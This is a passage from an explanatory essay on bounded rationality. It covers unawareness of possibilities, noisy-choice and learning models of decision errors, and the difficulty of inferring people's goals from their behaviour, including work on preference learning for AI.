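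| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

This table leaves out nearly everything in the cook's life, including what she will eat tomorrow. Savage thought that nobody could plan a whole life as one decision, so we have to apply decision theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions like this one. He admitted that he found it hard to say how people arrive at these descriptions or what justifies them.

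Like the commuter who overlooked the train, the cook can follow the theory perfectly and still leave out what matters most. If a guest is allergic to eggs, choosing the best row could put him in hospital. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she could have known. She should have included the allergy if he had told her about it, but she may have had no reason to if he didn't know about it himself.

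### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The cook might have considered an unknown allergy and dismissed it as improbable, but an agent who is unaware of a possibility has never thought of it, so she doesn't have even an imprecise probability for it. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss agents who suspect they are unaware of something. Such an agent can add a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", but she will struggle to judge how likely it is or how bad it would be. Kollin and colleagues think precise probabilities are especially arbitrary here.

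Agents also need a way to revise their beliefs when a new possibility occurs to them. Bayes's rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, doesn't cover this because it applies only to possibilities the agent has already considered. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013) that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has flu with probability 0.6 and a cold with probability 0.4. She then hears of a new virus and gives it a probability of 0.1. She should lower the other two to 0.54 and 0.36, so flu is still one and a half times as likely as a cold.

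Steele and Stefánsson argue that this doesn't hold in general. Suppose a commuter thinks she is equally likely to be late or on time, and then it occurs to her that the drivers might go on strike. Being late should now seem more likely than being on time, even though she had already considered both outcomes. If theorists haven't agreed on how an ideal agent should respond to new possibilities, it is hard to call ordinary people incompetent for responding inconsistently.

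### Incompetence or a limit on any agent

People can get better at choosing small worlds if they find out what they left out. A cook who made a guest ill by not asking about allergies will ask next time. Forecasters in tournaments also became more accurate with practice, because they eventually learned how the events they had predicted turned out. But nobody gets feedback about how a donation affects the twenty-fifth century, so even someone who had made ten thousand donations would have learned nothing from them about their distant effects. If people judge such effects badly, we can't conclude that they have practised too little.

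A better test is to compare the agent with the best possible reasoner who has the same evidence. General Tilney does badly by this standard. Kühberger does well, because the best possible reasoner would also have saved the boy.

An agent can still be incompetent in cases like these, because doing better doesn't require knowing the future. A minister who closes a hospital and ignores all the effects after the first year, because "nobody can predict the future", treats a complex case as a simple one. A man makes the opposite mistake if he won't help an old woman across the road for fear that doing so could eventually bring a tyrant to power.

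Research can also extend what people can foresee. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that we can have good reason to expect certain patterns of action to have better consequences, even though we don't know what most of those consequences are. No donor can see how one bed net affected the population, but researchers can compare birth rates in many places where fewer children have died. Better studies could narrow the range of reasonable probabilities, and donors could learn from them without feedback of their own. Research is much less promising for effects over thousands of years. Friederich argues that serious attempts to improve the distant future are inherently hard to predict and tend to backfire.

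Greaves notes that choosing a degree, a job or whether to have children can also meet her conditions for complex cluelessness, though most people don't find such choices paralysing. A woman choosing between two jobs will learn only a little from her own career, but she can ask people who have done either job. If the evidence still doesn't favour either option after that, she can choose either without being irrational. If she never asked anyone, at least some of her uncertainty comes from a lack of skill or effort.

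## How to model agents whose rationality is partial or learned

An economist predicting which of two jobs a woman will take usually can't observe how carefully she has compared them. The standard approach is to assume that she will take the one with the higher expected utility, whether or not she reasons that way. Many of the experiments suggest that this assumption is often false for individuals, but a well-known reply from economists is that it doesn't need to be true.

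### Friedman's billiard player

Milton Friedman gave this reply in 1953. He argued that we should judge a theory by how accurately it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. His best-known example, which he and Savage had used before, is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, measures the angles by eye, and calculates where to hit the ball. He does none of this, and if we asked him how he plays, he might say that he just figures it out.

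Friedman trusts the prediction because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results as the calculation would not be an expert. He is right, but a beginner's shots obey the same physics, and she will still miss many that the calculation predicts she will make. The expert learned to make them through years of practice, so the analogy only supports treating people as if they optimised in tasks they have practised. It doesn't support treating the woman choosing a job that way, because she has chosen only a few jobs before.

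Friedman also points out that the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. He thinks any hypothesis includes an account of where it works. Economists and psychologists have developed three main alternatives to full rationality for modeling people who have had little practice or feedback.

### Noisy choice

In noisy choice models, people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(λ*u*), where *u* is the option's expected utility and λ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options whose expected utilities differ by *d*, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ*d*)).

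| λ | Better option by 1 | Better option by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

In the original umbrella example, carrying the umbrella was better by 1, so a walker with a λ of 1 would carry it on 73% of such days. The model implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which is plausible.

A low λ doesn't necessarily mean that she chooses badly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often derive this formula by assuming that the agent chooses perfectly but knows things that the researcher doesn't. Perhaps the walker left her umbrella at home on some days because her wrist hurt.

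A more serious weakness is that this model does not account for systematic mistakes. In the Allais problem, the difference in expected utility between A and B is the same as between C and D, so someone with a fixed λ should choose A over B with the same probability, *p*, as C over D. If her mistakes are independent, the two violations, choosing A and D or choosing B and C, should each occur with probability *p*(1 − *p*). But the Japanese twins chose A and D about eight times as often as B and C. Models of particular mistakes, such as level-*k* reasoning and cursed equilibrium, can explain errors that go mostly one way, but only if researchers know which mistake to expect.

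Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, extends noisy choice to games. Each player chooses noisily but correctly predicts how often the others will take each action. The table applies this to the earlier matching pennies game in which the Matcher's prize was 3 on Left and 1 on Right, with the Mismatcher's prize set at 1.

| λ | Matcher chooses Left | Mismatcher chooses Right |
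|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 75% |

A noisy Matcher favours the side with the bigger prize, unlike the Matcher in the Nash equilibrium. The model allows for careless choices but still assumes that the players' expectations about each other are correct.

### Learning from feedback

If λ is fixed, a person is as likely to make a given mistake on the hundredth day as on the first. In learning models, her choices change with their results, as the pigeon's did when it pecked two keys for grain. Another simple rule, related to a method that Rawat and Rust describe called Q-learning, moves the estimated value of an option part of the way towards its latest result:

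new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Suppose the commuter thinks her usual bus is worth 9, and α is 0.2. If she is late and gets 0, her estimate falls to 7.2. If the bus is on time the next day and she gets 10, it rises to 7.76.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that the estimates in Q-learning converge on the true values if the learning rate α shrinks slowly enough and the learner keeps trying every option in every situation. The last condition means the learner must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. A commuter who always takes whatever currently looks best may never find out that the train is better. If she tried the train one morning, an observer who considered only that morning would count her choice as a mistake, even though it helped her learn.

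People can also learn from options they didn't take. In the experience-weighted attraction model, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much attention people pay to what those options would have given them. Suppose the commuter is late and hears that the train was on time. If δ is 0, she ignores the news, and if δ is 1, it affects her as much as if she had taken the train.

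Models like these can explain why cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls over ten rounds. They are much less useful for the first round, because they take their starting point as given. This is a serious limitation if we want to predict decisions people make only once or twice.

### Economising on thought

The third approach treats some mistakes as a sensible way to save effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent with one that needs only the information and computing power real organisms have. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) explains that Simon's agents "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that meets their standard. Resource-rational models go further and assume that people make the best use of limited time and attention.

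For example, suppose the commuter takes the earlier bus and could gain 0.95 per journey by switching to the train, but finding out about trains would take time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 5. She should not bother for a single journey, but she should look into it if she will make the journey 200 times, because switching would then gain her 190.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a similar standard for machines, Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality. A chess program meets this standard if no other program would play better on the same hardware within the same time limit. A program that would find the perfect move only after its time ran out does not qualify.

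Resource-rational models predict that people think harder when more is at stake, as some students in Alaoui and Penta's experiment did. But researchers can use effort, like fatigue, to explain any mistake unless they measure effort separately, for instance by timing people or checking whether the mistake disappears when people have a calculator.

It is also unclear whether limited computing power should change what we count as rational. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, point out that in medicine and law we want decisions that are as good as possible, not just adequate. A tired doctor may use her remaining attention well and still misdiagnose her patient. Pothos and Pleskac also note a lack of evidence that the incoherence people show harms them. If it does little harm, a resource-rational agent would not spend much effort on removing it.

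The three kinds of model make different predictions, which experimenters can test by changing practice and stakes separately.

| Model | Main assumption | Effect of practice | Effect of raising the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice with a fixed λ | People are equally reliable throughout | None | Fewer mistakes at once |
| Learning | Results make options more or less attractive | Fewer mistakes if feedback is informative | Little until results come in |
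| Resource-rational | Thinking has a cost | Fewer mistakes if practice makes thinking easier | More thinking, so fewer mistakes |

### Can λ stay the same?

If rationality is a general natural trait, a researcher could estimate a person's λ from choices between lotteries and use it to predict how well she will choose a pension. If it is instead a set of learned skills, λ should rise with practice and differ between domains, so the estimate from lotteries would predict her pension choice poorly. The professional poker players, for example, bluffed unpredictably in poker but played an unfamiliar card game badly, so a λ estimated from their poker could have overstated how well they would play the other game.

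Ignoring differences between people can also make a model underestimate how often they make large mistakes. Suppose half of a group are experts with a λ of 3 and the other half are beginners with a λ of 1. When one option is better by 1, the group chooses it 84% of the time, which fits a single λ of about 1.67. A researcher who uses that figure will predict that people choose the worse option only 0.7% of the time when the difference is 3. The actual rate is 2.4%, more than three times as high, because the beginners still make mistakes.

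The same issue comes up in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that developers usually hold λ fixed, which treats all mistakes as uniform noise. The paper proposes varying λ to give less weight to judgements that developers expect to be biased. This is sensible, but it doesn't correct those judgements. If most judges prefer an answer only because it is longer, a lower λ will weaken the effect of their preference but won't reverse it.

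### Competence or strength of preference?

Even if λ is constant, choices alone don't reveal it. Someone with a λ of 3 who prefers the train by 1 unit of utility will take it 95% of the time, and so will someone with a λ of 1 who prefers it by 3 units. The first person would choose more reliably if their preferences were equally strong, but here their choices look identical because the formula depends only on λ multiplied by the difference in utility.

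This is also true in games. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that under quantal response equilibrium, we can't distinguish a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational one with a lot at stake. Experimenters usually deal with this by paying people known amounts, but then they have to assume that players care only about money and that they all value it equally. The ultimatum game showed that players may care about fairness too.

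Even when an agent makes no mistakes, its behaviour can fit more than one goal. Suppose a woman walks home through a park. She might care only about getting home, or she might also gain 4 on entering the park and lose 4 on leaving it. If she has no preference for getting good things sooner, the extra gain and loss cancel out, so both theories predict the same route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish between goals that differ only by adjustments like this.

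### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Friedman noticed that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do. He thought we have to choose between them by an arbitrary principle such as Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this rule can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes.

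They describe a person as a combination of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. They suppose that an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so that more observation can't help. Any goal at all then fits her behaviour, provided that we combine it with a suitable planner. For example, these explanations all fit Ann's losing a game of chess:

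| Ann's goal | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win | She plays badly |
| To lose | She acts as if she wanted the opposite, and plays badly |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | She always does what she likes most |
| To avoid making exactly these moves | She always does what she likes least |

It seems obvious that Ann wanted to win, but that may not be the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and the planner. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ann's behaviour is 1,000 lines long. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because adding a line that applies the planner to the goal would turn the explanation into a program for her behaviour. The last three explanations in the table are among the simplest possible,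 because each adds only a few lines to that 1,000-line program.

Similarly, reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra lines. So "Ann wants to lose" is about as simple as "Ann wants to win", once we include the matching planner.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short. (Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol.) Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to include a lot of detail about people's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as they do about the Allais problem. Even the proven results are a serious problem, because someone who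 can't tell a person's goal from its opposite can't help them achieve it.

Other people may still be able to know what Ann wants. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. Lewis's principle of charity, from the argument from interpretation, is one such assumption. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, we can't measure how rational a person is from her behaviour alone, and must also assume something about what she wants or what sort of mistakes she makes.

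### Learning people's mistakes

One solution is to list likely mistakes and work out which combination of goals and mistakes best explains what a person does. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) for people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation.

In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her and the café 10, and she divides each value by one plus the number of minutes until she gets there. At the start, the doughnut shop is 4 minutes away and the café is 6, so she compares 6/5 = 1.2 with 10/7 = 1.4 and heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is still 2 minutes away, so she compares 6 with 10/3 = 3.3 and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route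 that avoids the shop.

In another case from Evans and colleagues, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that ignored temptation implied that the person preferred doughnuts, while theirs gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When they asked 50 people, 54% said the café.

The model works as intended, but this is weak evidence for it. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model matches their assumptions, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues recognise that the field needs other ways to test such models.

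Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the mistakes from data instead of listing them beforehand. They had simulated agents move around a grid containing rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and half of them also chose noisily. A neural network tried to infer each agent's goals, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward someone would get by pursuing the inferred goals perfectly. These are averages over six agents of each type:

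| Assumption about the agents | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| They plan well but choose noisily | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% |

Learning the agents' mistakes worked better overall than assuming the agents were either perfect or noisy. Treating noisy agents as perfect was much worse than treating perfect agents as noisy.

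But the network needed some help. When Shah and colleagues gave it no known goals and did not start it from perfect planning, it obtained at best about 3% of the maximum reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect. The network was also an imprecise planner. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact model of planning recovered 98% of the reward and the network about 87%.

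The method also assumes that an agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. If rational choice is a collection of narrow skills, we can't learn what mistakes someone makes with money by watching her play chess.

Once we understand an agent's mistake, it can help us infer what the agent wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for her favourite, which shows us which one she prefers.

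### Recent attempts to infer goals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tries to make a weaker assumption, requiring only a limit on how much each person loses through bad choices. Suppose two commuters have the same goals. One takes the bus and never loses more than 1 by choosing badly, while the other takes the train and never loses more than 0.5. The train can then be better than the bus by at most 1 and worse by at most 0.5. This range reflects the uncertainty about what the commuters prefer, but someone still has to supply the limits.

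*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) instead aims to find a goal that would lead a player to respond in roughly the same way as her real one. That may be enough for an opponent who wants to predict her moves, but not for someone who wants to know what would benefit her.

Another idea is to compare people in order to separate their shared values from their biases. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which this is possible. The most important condition is that no bias is common to everyone. This may hold if people learn their biases from different experiences, but if some biases are part of human nature, the method will misclassify them as values.

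Researchers can also record how long people take to choose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that choices between two options are not enough to adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences, but that choices and response times together are. It uses a standard model in which a person's leaning drifts towards the better option, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries and she decides. The stronger her preference, the faster the drift. λ is the distance between the boundaries, so people who wait for a clearer leaning have a higher λ.

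Response times can distinguish the two people who take the train 95% of the time. By the usual formula for average decision times, the careful person with a weak preference takes nine times as long as the hasty person with a strong one. But the comparison assumes that their leanings fluctuate equally, and a slow answer might also come from someone who is tired or reading carefully. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that inferences from response times depend on assumptions about noise. Still, response times are easy to collect, because most computerised experiments already record them. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that using them improved predictions in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards.

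An agent is also hard to model when we don't know its beliefs. Suppose dark skies and forecasts of rain have always coincided, and a woman has always carried an umbrella on those days. We don't know which of the two she relies on, so we can't predict what she will do when they disagree. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues more generally that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals how it thinks the world works, which limits how well we can predict what it will do in new situations.

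### When to assume full rationality

Modelers don't always need to assume anything about rationality. If a bus company wants to know how many people will travel next Monday and nothing has changed, it can look at previous Mondays. Rawat and Rust explain that economists need to infer preferences when they want to predict the effects of something new or judge whether people will be better off.

Full rationality is a fairly safe assumption when people have made the same kind of choice many times, with clear and prompt feedback and something at stake. Choosing a familiar driving route comes close to meeting these conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption can also be good enough when individual mistakes cancel out, or when we only need to know the direction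 of an effect, such as whether a higher price will reduce sales.

Buying a car is a less clear case. Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, so there was little evidence about the effects of lowering them. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danes' preferences from the cars they owned and traded. It found that lowering this tax and raising the tax on petrol could make most people better off, increase revenue from cars and reduce emissions. But most people buy only a few cars in their lives, and may misjudge what they will spend on fuel. The predictions about sales could still be right, since buyers might keep making the same mistake. The conclusion that people would be better off is less secure, because it treats their choices as evidence of what is good for them.

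When an agent may not be fully rational, it helps to measure its beliefs, goals and mistakes separately. Suppose a financial adviser meets a man who keeps all his retirement savings in cash. He may hate risk, or he may not realise how much inflation will reduce the value of his money. The adviser can ask him how much he thinks his savings will buy in twenty years. If he guesses far too much, she can correct him and see whether he still wants to keep it all in cash.

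She could also give him a practice problem about savings with a stated goal, such as maximizing his chance of reaching a certain sum. Since she knows the goal, any mistakes must come from how he pursues it. The problem should be about savings because his skill at other tasks may not carry over. Asking him the same question again a week later would show how noisy his answers are. Someone who picks the better option 95% of the time will give the same answer twice about 91% of the time, compared with about 61% for someone who picks it 73% of the time. Repetition won't reveal a mistake he makes every time, so she also needs the practice problem.

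If he predicts inflation correctly, solves the practice problem and still wants to keep everything in cash, she has good reason to think he just dislikes risk. If he fails the practice problem, she should teach him to solve it before treating his choice as evidence of what he wants.
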